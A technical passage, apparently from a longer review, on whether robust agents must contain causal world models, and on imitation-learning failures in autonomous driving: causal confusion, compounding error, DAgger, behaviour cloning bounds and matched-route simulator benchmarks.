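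Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables. They used the method to infer the probabilities and which variable caused the other. With a regret bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, it found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used a program rather than trained networks as the agents. The program computed the best action and, where the bound also allowed the worse one, chose between the two at random. The test supports the claim that the method tolerates mistakes, but real agents' mistakes are probably less random, and a systematic bias towards caution would shift every switching point the same way.

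### How well the conditions fit driving

Choosing a speed before a bend can be treated as a single decision, but driving as a whole can't, because each action changes the position, speed and view from which the driver takes the next one. This is also why a cloned policy's small errors can build up. Richens and Everitt's 2024 proofs exclude tasks in which actions affect later decisions this way. They expect their theorems to extend to such tasks because, they say, the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

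Even for the single bend, the restriction means that stopping distance cannot be one of the world's variables, because it depends on how hard the car brakes and so lies downstream of the action. The modeller has to build it into the utility function, which the experimenter knows in advance. The experimenter then recovers how weather, surface and grip depend on one another, but the proof takes as given the formula for stopping distance, v²/(2μg), which is arguably the part of the traction model that a driver most needs.

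Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred is less of a weakness than it seems. Adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, and Richens and Everitt point out that the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. But perhaps no agent can do the harder task. If the agent in the bend example does not know q and cannot see the road, it has to behave the same way at q = 0, where slowing wastes 1, and at q = 1, where keeping speed has an expected cost of 4, compared with 1 for slowing. The lowest regret it can guarantee is 0.75, which it achieves by slowing with probability 0.75. A causal model would not reduce that regret, but seeing some of the road surface might.

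The set of shifts is also very large. Ten variables with two values each can be fixed all at once in 1,024 ways, not counting mixtures of these. Many of the combinations never happen on a road, such as glare ice with excellent grip or heavy snowfall from a clear sky. An agent could drive well on every Norwegian road all winter and still not meet the theorem's premise. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. That seems plausible, but they don't work out which part.

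The theorem implies that an agent whose policy does not encode the causal model must do badly under some shift in the set. It does not specify which one, and the shift could be an unrealistic one that a developer would not much care about, such as snow from a clear sky. This is a reason to favour tests with conditions that do occur, such as salted roads and black ice.

Finally, being able to extract a model from an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent stores the model or plans with it. A lookup table could drive perfectly in the bend example with one rule, to slow if q is above 0.25. The table doesn't contain the number 0.4 and does no planning, yet the experimenter can still recover 0.4 by combining the rule with the known costs. Pearl's claim that robustness requires a causal model is therefore true here only in the weakest of the senses set out earlier.

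### What the training data must contain

The theorem has a more practical use when we ask how the table's rule was produced. If a training method reliably produces agents with low regret under all these shifts, its data and built-in assumptions must together be enough to identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the ordinary problem of transfer, which is training in one set of conditions for use in another.

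Recordings in which white roads tend to be slippery cannot by themselves show which way the arrow between surface and colour points because, as in the sprinkler example, they fit a graph with the arrow reversed equally well. Unlabelled camera images from changed conditions could help. If a crew ices some roads and the images turn whiter, the surface must affect the colour. Assumptions built into the learning method can also determine the direction, provided they are true.

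The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this limitation. It states that in almost all environments, observation alone cannot answer every question about interventions without added assumptions. Richens and Everitt explain that this does not imply that a robust agent needs a causal model, because choosing good actions requires answering far fewer causal questions than the complete list, and because agents can also learn by acting and observing the results. Their own theorem, however, shows that perfect policies for all the shifts contain enough information to answer every interventional question about the variables that affect the utility.

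Transportability theory, which Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed, gives conditions under which an analyst can transfer a causal result from one setting to another, given a graph and some knowledge of what differs. For example, the earlier braking distances from 15 m/s were 14 m on dry roads and 57 m on packed snow. Suppose that snow covers 10% of roads in one region and 60% in another. If the regions differ in nothing else, an analyst can reuse the two distances and change only the weights. The average braking distance rises from about 18 m to about 40 m, and the analyst needs no braking tests in the snowier region to calculate this. If drivers there also fit winter tyres, the 57 m figure no longer applies, and someone has to measure the distance on snow again.

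Transportability results give valuable guidance to a developer who is willing to write down a causal graph, but they do not prove that agents need one. According to Richens and Everitt, these results apply when all the assumptions are about causal structure, whereas neural networks also rely on many other built-in tendencies to generalise, and these might be enough for a given task. Assuming that agents can use only causal assumptions would beg the question of whether they need a causal model.

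A much older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), is famous for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem itself shows something weaker, roughly that under strong assumptions the best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A car that drives at 10 km/h whatever the conditions also responds in a fixed way, but it isn't a model of the road in any ordinary sense. Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a more precise, causal replacement.

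### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act repeatedly and change the world. In this setting, taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a junction, stopping and then turning left, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

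The agent has to be competent at every goal up to depth n, succeeding at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An outsider can then extract an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.073 at depth 100 and 0.023 at depth 1,000, so an agent needs a more accurate model to handle deeper goals.

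The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose a car braking hard at one wet corner slides 40% of the time. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways: brake there ten times and slide at most r times, or brake there ten times and slide more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. When r is 3, the car is more likely to slide more than r times (62%), and when r is 4, it is more likely to slide at most r times (63%). A good agent therefore switches its choice between r = 3 and r = 4, so the outsider can infer that the sliding probability is between about 0.36 and 0.45.

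The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If the car slides once in a thousand times, then at depth 100 and δ = 0.1 the theorem permits an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The extracted model could therefore assign a slide zero probability and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn low-probability transitions. In driving, these include many of the dangerous ones.

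They also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have a world model. To reach a state in one move, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get there, not how likely that action is to succeed, so its choices give no useful bound on the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience of an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could handle goals of greater depth n, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, yet the extraction still worked well on average. This is encouraging for the method, but an environment with 20 fully visible states is far simpler than a street. An experimenter also cannot give bets about ten slides to a driving policy that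 accepts only route instructions.

The larger difficulty for driving is that the 2025 theorem concerns new goals in a world with fixed dynamics, whereas on the snowy bend the goal is the same as in summer and the dynamics have changed. An agent could excel at reaching every destination and performing every manoeuvre on roads with μ = 0.8, but the model in its policy would be a model of those roads. Including grip in the state would help, since ice would then be another state with its own fixed transition probabilities. But the theorem would apply only if the agent could observe grip directly and was already competent on ice.

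Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their example has two variables, X and Y, that change at the same time. Suppose X is ice on a road and Y is the whiteness of its surface. An agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, which normally fit "ice causes whiteness" and "whiteness causes ice" equally well. But if someone paints the road white, the agent needs to know the causal direction to predict whether the road will also become icy.

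### Randomness and hidden states

Real policies often choose randomly between actions, and no car sees the whole state of the road. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to both cases. The guarantee is somewhat weaker with random choices. For P = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, goals of depth 201 limit the error to about 0.078, compared with 0.052 in the original theorem. δ must also be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options of an either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices carry no information.

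The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, so that the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can recognise them, and that an agent can reach them by wandering at random for long enough. The agent only has to judge, at the start, which of two outcomes random wandering will more often produce. The conclusion could fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes. Cifuentes also suggests that it might fail if delay were penalised. Delay is undesirable in driving, and wandering at random is much worse, so this extension probably has little relevance to cars.

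Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, approaches hidden states differently, through bets about future observations, and reaches a result about memory that does bear on occlusion. Take the earlier test with two identical images of a parked van, where a child has walked behind the van in the first case but not in the second. Suppose the chance that someone will come into view as the car passes is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, and the agent must bet on whether this will happen. An agent that remembers the child wins 80% of its bets in both cases. An agent that treats the cases alike must make the same bet in both, or choose at random with the same odds. If the cases are equally common, it wins half its bets whatever it does, which is 37.5% fewer than the agent that remembers. Low regret on such bets therefore requires some memory of the child.

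Whether driving requires it is less clear, since the possible errors in driving are not equally bad. If the penalty is 1 for slowing and 100 for hitting someone, the agent should slow whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%. If most of those appearances would end in a collision at full speed, the agent should slow for both vans, and an agent with no memory loses nothing by treating them alike. Nayebi accepts this kind of limit, writing that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. Memory becomes necessary when the right actions for the two vans differ, as they would if the 20% were 0.2%.

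Nayebi also replaced the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal with a limit on average regret, which is easier for a real agent to meet and for a tester to check. But a low average can still include large errors in rare situations. In the version for fully visible environments, the guarantee applies to the average error over all transitions. If 1% of transitions involved icy states, an agent could be completely wrong about ice and raise the average error by no more than 0.01.

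### Interventions but not counterfactuals

Nayebi asked how much causal content the extracted model has in the fully visible version. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the transition probabilities describe the effects of interventions such as hard or gentle braking. They do not in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions, such as whether gentle braking would have prevented a crash that followed hard braking.

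For example, suppose that hard braking and gentle braking each end in a crash half the time, and that a patch of oil is on the road, by chance, half the time. In one possible world, neither kind of braking can stop the car on oil, but both work without it. In another, hard braking fails only when there is oil, because the wheels lock, and gentle braking fails only when there is none, because the driver comes in faster. An agent choosing between the two actions faces the same odds in both worlds. But when hard braking ends in a crash, gentle braking would always have prevented it in the second world and never in the first.

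Telling the two worlds apart requires knowing what the chance factors are and how they affect both actions. This problem doesn't arise in a world without chance, where each state and action has exactly one outcome. Interventional probabilities are normally enough for choosing the next action, so this gap matters less for driving than for investigating the crash. Bareinboim and colleagues, however, propose agents that reason counterfactually about their own intended actions, which could help when an agent's inclinations carry information that its recorded inputs lack.

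### An objection to guarantees over all goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the competence these theorems assume is unattainable. They prove that any imperfect agent that always responds to the same state and goal with the same action will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals become deep enough. They argue that because a real agent is good at some things and bad at others, a guarantee that depends on its worst goal is uninformative.

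This does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the maximum depth in advance. The agents in Lu and colleagues' proof also have no memory, which handicaps them on goals with many ordered steps. Richens and colleagues had already pointed out that their proof uses only a small family of goals, about n for each transition, so the agent needn't be good at everything. Still, the objection seems right about the agents people actually build. For example, an agent that drives very well in town but very badly on ice does not satisfy a uniform bound over both.

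Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. For P = 0.4, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.036, about half that of the 2025 theorem. The bound holds however badly the agent does elsewhere. A developer could focus on the few transitions that matter most, such as what happens when the car brakes at 15 m/s on packed snow.

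However, the certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. Someone therefore has to measure how often the car slides before certifying that the agent has it right. They can do this on a test track for packed snow and a given set of tyres. Different tyres change the true probability, so the old certificate no longer applies.

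## Experiments on imitation: wrong cues and growing errors

The theorems describe agents that already cope with a wide range of changes, but cloned driving policies often fail even on the kind of road that their developers recorded, without snow or roadworks. Researchers have two main explanations. The policy may rely on a spurious cue, an input that predicts the right action in the recordings but is not a reason for it. Or the policy's small errors may carry the car into situations that the recordings do not cover.

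### The brake light on the dashboard

The best-known example of a spurious cue in driving comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn from the same recordings. Model A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B sees the same image with the dashboard hidden. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models predict the recorded actions well, but model A learns to brake only when the light is on, so it drives badly on the road. Model B drives well despite having less information.

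The light predicts braking well because people brake for seconds at a time. At ten frames a second, a three-second stop fills 30 frames, and the light is already on in all but the first, when the driver decides to brake. In the notation used earlier, P(brake | light on) is close to 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching the light on by hand gives a driver no reason to brake.

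De Haan and colleagues tested whether networks rely on such cues in five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an added cue. In the games, this cue was a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But when they performed the tasks themselves, the networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never did as well. In Pong, the network given the previous action scored worse than the other network, even though it predicted held-out actions better.

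The cue in these tasks was artificial, so the results show that cloning can fail this way but not how often it does. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by other researchers that is closer to real driving. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's recent path as well as the current view predicted the expert's driving on held-out recordings better than one that received only the current view. But when it drove, it scored about half as well on distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

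### Choosing a causal graph by intervention

De Haan and colleagues propose learning many policies at once and then choosing between them by experiment. If the input consists of n separate variables, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, because each variable either influences the expert's action or does not. During training, the method hides a random subset of the variables and gives the network a record of which ones are hidden, so that a single network learns a policy for every graph. With two variables, a pedestrian and a brake light, it learns four policies: one that uses both, one that uses neither, one that uses only the pedestrian, and one that uses only the brake light.

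The recordings cannot be used to select the right policy, because relying on the brake light lowers the prediction error. The method therefore runs some of the policies and records the total reward for each run. It assumes that each variable raises or lowers the expected reward independently, so it needs to estimate only one weight per variable instead of testing every graph. The Pong experiment had 30 variables, which allow about a billion graphs. A second version finds the situations where the candidate policies differ most and obtains the expert's action in them.

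In MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the correct graph, and after tens of runs its policies performed almost as well as networks that had never seen the cue. It also helped in all three Atari games when it ran the policies, but not when it queried the expert. The method needs variables that each stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables together, the average score fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images are not divided into separate variables for pedestrians and brake lights, and de Haan and colleagues did not test the method on realistic driving.

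The recovered graph also covers much less than a causal model of the road would. It shows which inputs the expert responds to, but not how braking affects the car. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and ignores the dashboard light uses the right cues, but it will still brake too late on ice if all its training recordings come from dry roads.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a wrong cue that they had not introduced deliberately. They cloned an automated expert in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy received a camera image, a route command and the car's own speed. Sometimes it stopped, for example at a red light, and never started again, which they call the inertia problem.

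Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car records ten frames a second. In about 299 of the 300 frames, the right action is to stay stopped. A policy based only on speed, which keeps a stopped car stopped, is therefore right in more than 99% of these frames, but the car never moves again.

Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed drive to inertia if the car had stood still for at least eight seconds when time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they added training data. Most of their best results came from policies trained on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100, probably because the extra hours mostly repeated common situations.

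The policy needs the car's speed to decide whether to speed up or slow down, so hiding it would not be a good remedy. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict the speed from the image, so that it would rely more on visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90% on empty roads, from 54 to 56% in regular traffic and from 13 to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues call the change "not a final solution".

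When engineers pick a system's causes by hand, they can make the traffic light an explicit variable. Codevilla and colleagues say such a system should not, in theory, suffer from inertia, but the one they tested, CAL, succeeded on only 25% of drives on empty roads in the new town and weather. They explain that engineers may leave out causes that matter, and that the system cannot recover if perception misses one.

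Policies can also get stuck repeating an action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns from human drivers at yellow lights. Its previous action almost always predicts the next one, so after braking once by mistake it keeps braking. Other researchers call this the copycat problem. Hiding the previous action is not enough if the policy receives several past frames, because it can infer that action from them. Hiding the past frames as well would remove information the policy needs, such as the fact that a child has just walked behind a van.

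### How small errors grow

Errors can also build up without any misleading input. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a cloned policy's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action at step t, in the situations that the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Before its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert would be, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case, the car never recovers and pays the full cost at that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

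extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

At ten decisions a second, a policy makes 600 decisions in a minute. If ε = 0.001, it makes an average of 0.6 mistakes per minute in situations the expert encounters, but the bound on the extra cost over that minute is 600² × 0.001, or 360.

The expected loss reaches 360 decisions only if all the risk of a mistake falls on the first decision, giving the car a 60% chance of losing the whole minute. If the risk is 0.001 at every step and the car never recovers, the expected loss is about 149 decisions. It is lower still if the car can recover, as real cars often do, because a car 10 cm from the centre of its lane is still in a fairly ordinary situation. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 1,440, which is useless to a developer because it exceeds the number of decisions.

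### What interactive correction changes

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). A policy first learns from the expert's recordings. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labelled situations to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. Over time, the data include more of the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

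This leads to a different bound. Imagine a series of drives in which the policy controls the car for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Increasing t by one adds cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert at the extra step. If u is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the total extra cost over T steps is at most

uTε

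With u = 1, this gives a bound of 0.6 for the same minute of driving. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, which may be higher than 0.001 even if the policy's rate on the expert's recordings is 0.001. The value of u is 1 if the bound is on the number of disagreements with the expert. If one wrong action takes the car onto the verge and the expert needs 30 decisions to get it back, u could be 30, and the bound would be 18. If one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, u is 600 and the bound is 360 again.

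Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers, where the kart could fall off. A simple policy steered five times a second using a small version of the game image. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a character trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings did not show what to do right next to one.

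On a public road, an unfinished policy would have to make dangerous mistakes before the expert could label them. Developers can collect and label some of these mistakes in simulation, but they need an expert who can judge simulated situations, often without the feel of the car.

### When cloning avoids the growth

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can often avoid it. They analyse whole drives rather than single decisions, and use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave the expert's action. Because the policy and the expert take the same actions until their first disagreement, the share of drives with any disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving.

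For an expert who always responds to a situation in the same way, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the most that one drive can gain or lose. Suppose there are 10,000 recorded drives of one minute each, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05. With R = 600, the bound is about 8.4 decisions. For two-minute drives it doubles, to 16.8, but does not quadruple. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, so these figures are only an illustration.

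This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. If a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step, about 45% of one-minute drives contain a mistake. If only the share of drives with a mistake is known, guaranteeing a cost of no more than 0.6 requires that share to be at most one in a thousand, which means an error rate below two in a million per step. Foster and colleagues show that enough complete recordings can produce such a policy under certain conditions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the cost relative to the total available reward.

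The main condition is that training must be able to choose a policy that matches the expert's rule exactly. This is doubtful for human drivers, who use mirrors, sounds and memories that a camera-based policy may not have. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as driving networks normally do. When experts vary their responses, as people do, the error generally falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive methods to have advantages in practice.

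*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that because steering is continuous, no policy can match an exact steering angle in the strict sense that the 2024 analysis needs. The paper proves that errors can then grow exponentially, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. At ten decisions a second, a 1 mm deviation that grows by 1% at each decision reaches about 39 cm in a minute.

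The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two systems that respond differently to control, each with an expert suited to it. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the experts well must destabilise one of the two. Leaving the controls alone would be stable but would not imitate either expert. The argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, and the researchers note that a learner that knew them could in principle avoid the problem.

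This is probably the best argument for a causal model from the work on imitation, since knowing the dynamics lets one predict the effect of an intervention on the steering wheel. But Simchowitz and colleagues also suggest alternatives to a causal model: recording more varied expert behaviour, using policies with a suitable kind of randomness, or committing to several actions at a time (action chunking). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies.

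### The dispute over causal confusion

Spencer and colleagues argue that the failures called causal confusion are cases of covariate shift driven by feedback. A policy's actions change what it observes next, and the inputs that best predict actions, such as the previous action, are often the ones whose frequencies change most. J. Andrew Bagnell, a coauthor of the paper, also worked on the T²ε bound and DAgger.

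Spencer and colleagues' main objection is that they could find no confounder in de Haan and colleagues' tasks. Confounding requires an unobserved common cause of the situation and the expert's action, which would make P(action | do(situation)) differ from P(action | situation). In these tasks, the previous state and action were observed. Given unlimited recordings of every situation, a flexible enough network would learn the right response to each one. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures come from too little data or from a network that cannot represent the expert's rule.

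Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which de Haan and others had reported that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. On the standard version of Hopper, a policy cloned from 25 demonstrations scored 3,258 on average, against 3,554 for the expert. This is good evidence that cloning need not fail on such tasks, but weaker evidence about driving. Spencer and colleagues say that the standard benchmarks are too easy to show the problems that developers meet on real roads.

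They sort imitation problems into three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's rule exactly. Developers should collect more data and use a flexible network.
- In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the rule, and the policy reaches situations that the expert never visits. Developers then need an expert who can correct the policy interactively.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network cannot represent the rule, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the policy reaches.

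Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime, which uses a simulator but no further help from the expert. One version runs the policy in the simulator, then gives more weight to expert recordings of the situations the policy reaches. If the policy spends 2% of its time near the kerb and the expert spent 0.1%, each recording made there counts 20 times. If no situation is more than C times as common for the policy as for the expert, plain cloning falls short of the expert by at most TCuε. With C = 20 and u = 1, this is 12 for the one-minute drive. Accurate reweighting brings the bound back towards 0.6. Spencer and colleagues could not show a practical advantage on the standard benchmarks, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert.

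### Telling the two explanations apart

The two sides use different terms but agree on some points. De Haan and colleagues describe causal confusion as a problem that distribution shift brings out, and Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Their disagreement matters most when the expert has information that the policy lacks.

Suppose human drivers sometimes wait at a green light because they hear a siren, but the car has no microphone. Drivers who hear nothing move off at once, so in 90% of the frames that show a stationary car at a green light, the driver is waiting for an ambulance. A policy cloned from these recordings learns that a car stationary at a green light should usually wait. If the policy stops at a green light by mistake, there is almost certainly no siren, and it should go. More recordings would only make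 its 90% estimate more precise. The right response to the same observation has changed, so this is not covariate shift as defined earlier.

Without the siren, a car stopped at a green light is rare in the recordings but common once the policy starts making mistakes. Because the right response is to go in both cases, this is covariate shift, and enough recordings of cars moving off should fix it.

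A tester could distinguish these cases by having a human driver take over after the policy has stopped the car, then comparing the driver's choice with recorded choices in matching situations. If the human drives on when the recorded drivers waited, something unobserved influenced the recorded drivers' choices. If the choices match, the policy had too little data or learned from it badly.

Inertia failures rose with more data, which fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation at least as well as it fits a hidden cause. Codevilla and colleagues' extra data added little variety, and networks trained on the same data with different random starting points behaved differently. One crashed more often, while another kept stopping when there was no danger.

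Other tests can show whether a policy relies on a cue, lacks examples of recovery, or both. Testers could switch on the brake light in a recorded image and change nothing else. If the policy brakes, it relies on the light. They could also start the car half a metre from the centre of its lane with all the usual cues in place. If the policy cannot steer back, hiding the brake light will not help.

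Wrong cues and growing errors need different remedies. Removing a misleading cue doesn't show an agent how to steer a kart back from the edge of the track, and reweighting the recordings doesn't help if none of them shows the edge. DAgger can address both problems because it collects examples of recovery from the edge as well as cases in which the brake light is on but there is no reason to brake. However, it may need many more expert labels. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match their method, which used far fewer.

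### Using the driver's gaze

A record of where the driver was looking might help if the difficulty is that recordings do not show why a driver braked. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of people driving in CARLA and playing Atari games. They trained networks to copy the recorded actions and to concentrate their internal activity on the parts of the image where the person looked. The finished policy does not need gaze data to drive.

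GABRIL's driving experiments used 71 minutes of demonstrations on ten tasks that were chosen as likely to cause causal confusion. GABRIL raised the driving score over plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, which included new combinations of weather and lighting. The paper's headline figure of 76% is how much larger this gain was than the next best method's, which would therefore be a little under 5%.

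On ordinary Atari games, GABRIL scored 13.0% better than cloning on average. When the screen also showed the previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the advantage grew to 27.1%. Because GABRIL adds no new situations to the data, the larger advantage suggests that wrong cues caused some of the failures.

Gaze is only a rough guide to causes, however. People look at irrelevant things, and a driver who looks at a parked van may be thinking about a child who could be behind it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem, where the misleading information is spread over time rather than in one part of the image.

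### Correcting a policy after training

The problem has reappeared in recent work on robot arms. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves a large trained policy unchanged and adds a small network that corrects its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns to output the correction h − b, where h is the operator's action and b is the action the large policy proposed.

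Guo and colleagues withhold the proposed action b from the small network and give it only the size of the proposed movement. They prove that showing the network b would make its task equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning. The network could cancel b exactly by copying it with the sign reversed, and it would then have to learn the operator's whole action h from the images.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network raised the success rate to 95.0%, but it fell to 40.0% when the network also received b. On a real robot that inserted plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. A DAgger-style method that used the same two hours to retrain the large policy reached 20.0%. Each socket result comes from only 30 attempts.

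Guo and colleagues present this as causal confusion that no amount of data can remove, and they criticise Spencer and colleagues for denying that causal confusion exists. Guo and colleagues' theorem shows that the shortcut remains with any amount of data, but this does not quite settle the dispute, because a large network with enough data could take the shortcut and still learn the operator's actions correctly. The shortcut does harm because the correction network is small and has seen few takeovers, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis. The remedy, removing a misleading input, is closer to that of de Haan and colleagues.

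A similar design might let safety drivers adapt a driving policy to snow. Suppose the policy plans to enter a snowy bend at 15 m/s and the driver slows the car to 9 m/s. A correction network that does not see the plan can learn to subtract about 6 m/s on such bends. If the original policy has already slowed to 10 m/s for another reason, the same correction would slow the car to 4 m/s, unless the network could detect from its other inputs that a smaller correction was needed.

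## Simulator tests in conditions the driver never trained on

A tester can find out whether a cloned policy relies on the brake light by switching on the light and changing nothing else. Researchers have begun to test whole drives this way in simulators. A learned driver covers the same stretch of road twice, in the same traffic, with one difference between the runs.

### Why change one thing at a time

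Suppose a driver succeeds on 80% of ordinary routes and on 55% of a separate set of routes with unusual roadworks. The roadworks may have caused the lower score, but the second set may also have had busier junctions, and the tester cannot tell which was responsible from the two scores. In a matched pair, the tester runs the same route twice, once with standard roadworks and once with, for example, the warning sign removed. Removing the sign is an intervention, written do(sign = absent). If the driver repeatedly succeeds with the sign and fails without it, the missing sign caused the failures.

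An average score can also hide why a driver succeeds. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, the short-plan benchmark described earlier, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a new split of the recordings by area and trained copies of the same drivers on the original and new splits. They then compared the copies on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the copies from the original split had usually trained on another drive through the same place.

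The three drivers that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, in places that were new to them. A baseline that receives only the car's own motion, and so cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive, one of the three that use sensors, lost 6.9 points at spots that a training drive in the old division had passed, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

DiffusionDrive also maps its surroundings. When it was trained on the old division of the data, its road map was almost as accurate for ground hidden from its sensors as for visible ground. At new places, accuracy fell for both, but more for hidden ground. The driver had largely memorised the streets, so a tester who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that it had a good model of what lies behind obstacles.

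### Fail2Drive's matched routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 matched pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. In each pair, one route uses a standard CARLA situation or an open road, and the other adds something from one of 17 new scenario classes at the same place and in the same traffic. The routes average 219 m and most contain a single event, so a failure usually has one likely cause. Under the benchmark's rules, developers may not train on the new scenarios.

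Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned drivers, three times each. Five use cameras, and TransFuser++ uses a camera and a laser scanner (lidar). PlanT 2.0 has no sensors and receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. All seven succeeded less often on the changed routes. On average, a driver lost 22.8% of its original success rate, and the mean rate fell from 63% to 48%.

To compare types of change, the study takes the harmonic mean of the success rate S and CARLA's driving score D, which measures progress along the route minus penalties for collisions and traffic offences. This combined score, 2DS/(D + S), is zero if no route succeeds. Relative changes in it mean little for the weakest drivers. UniAD's score, for example, rose by 84% when it had to steer round unfamiliar obstacles, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. The table therefore covers the four drivers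 that scored above 70 on the ordinary routes.

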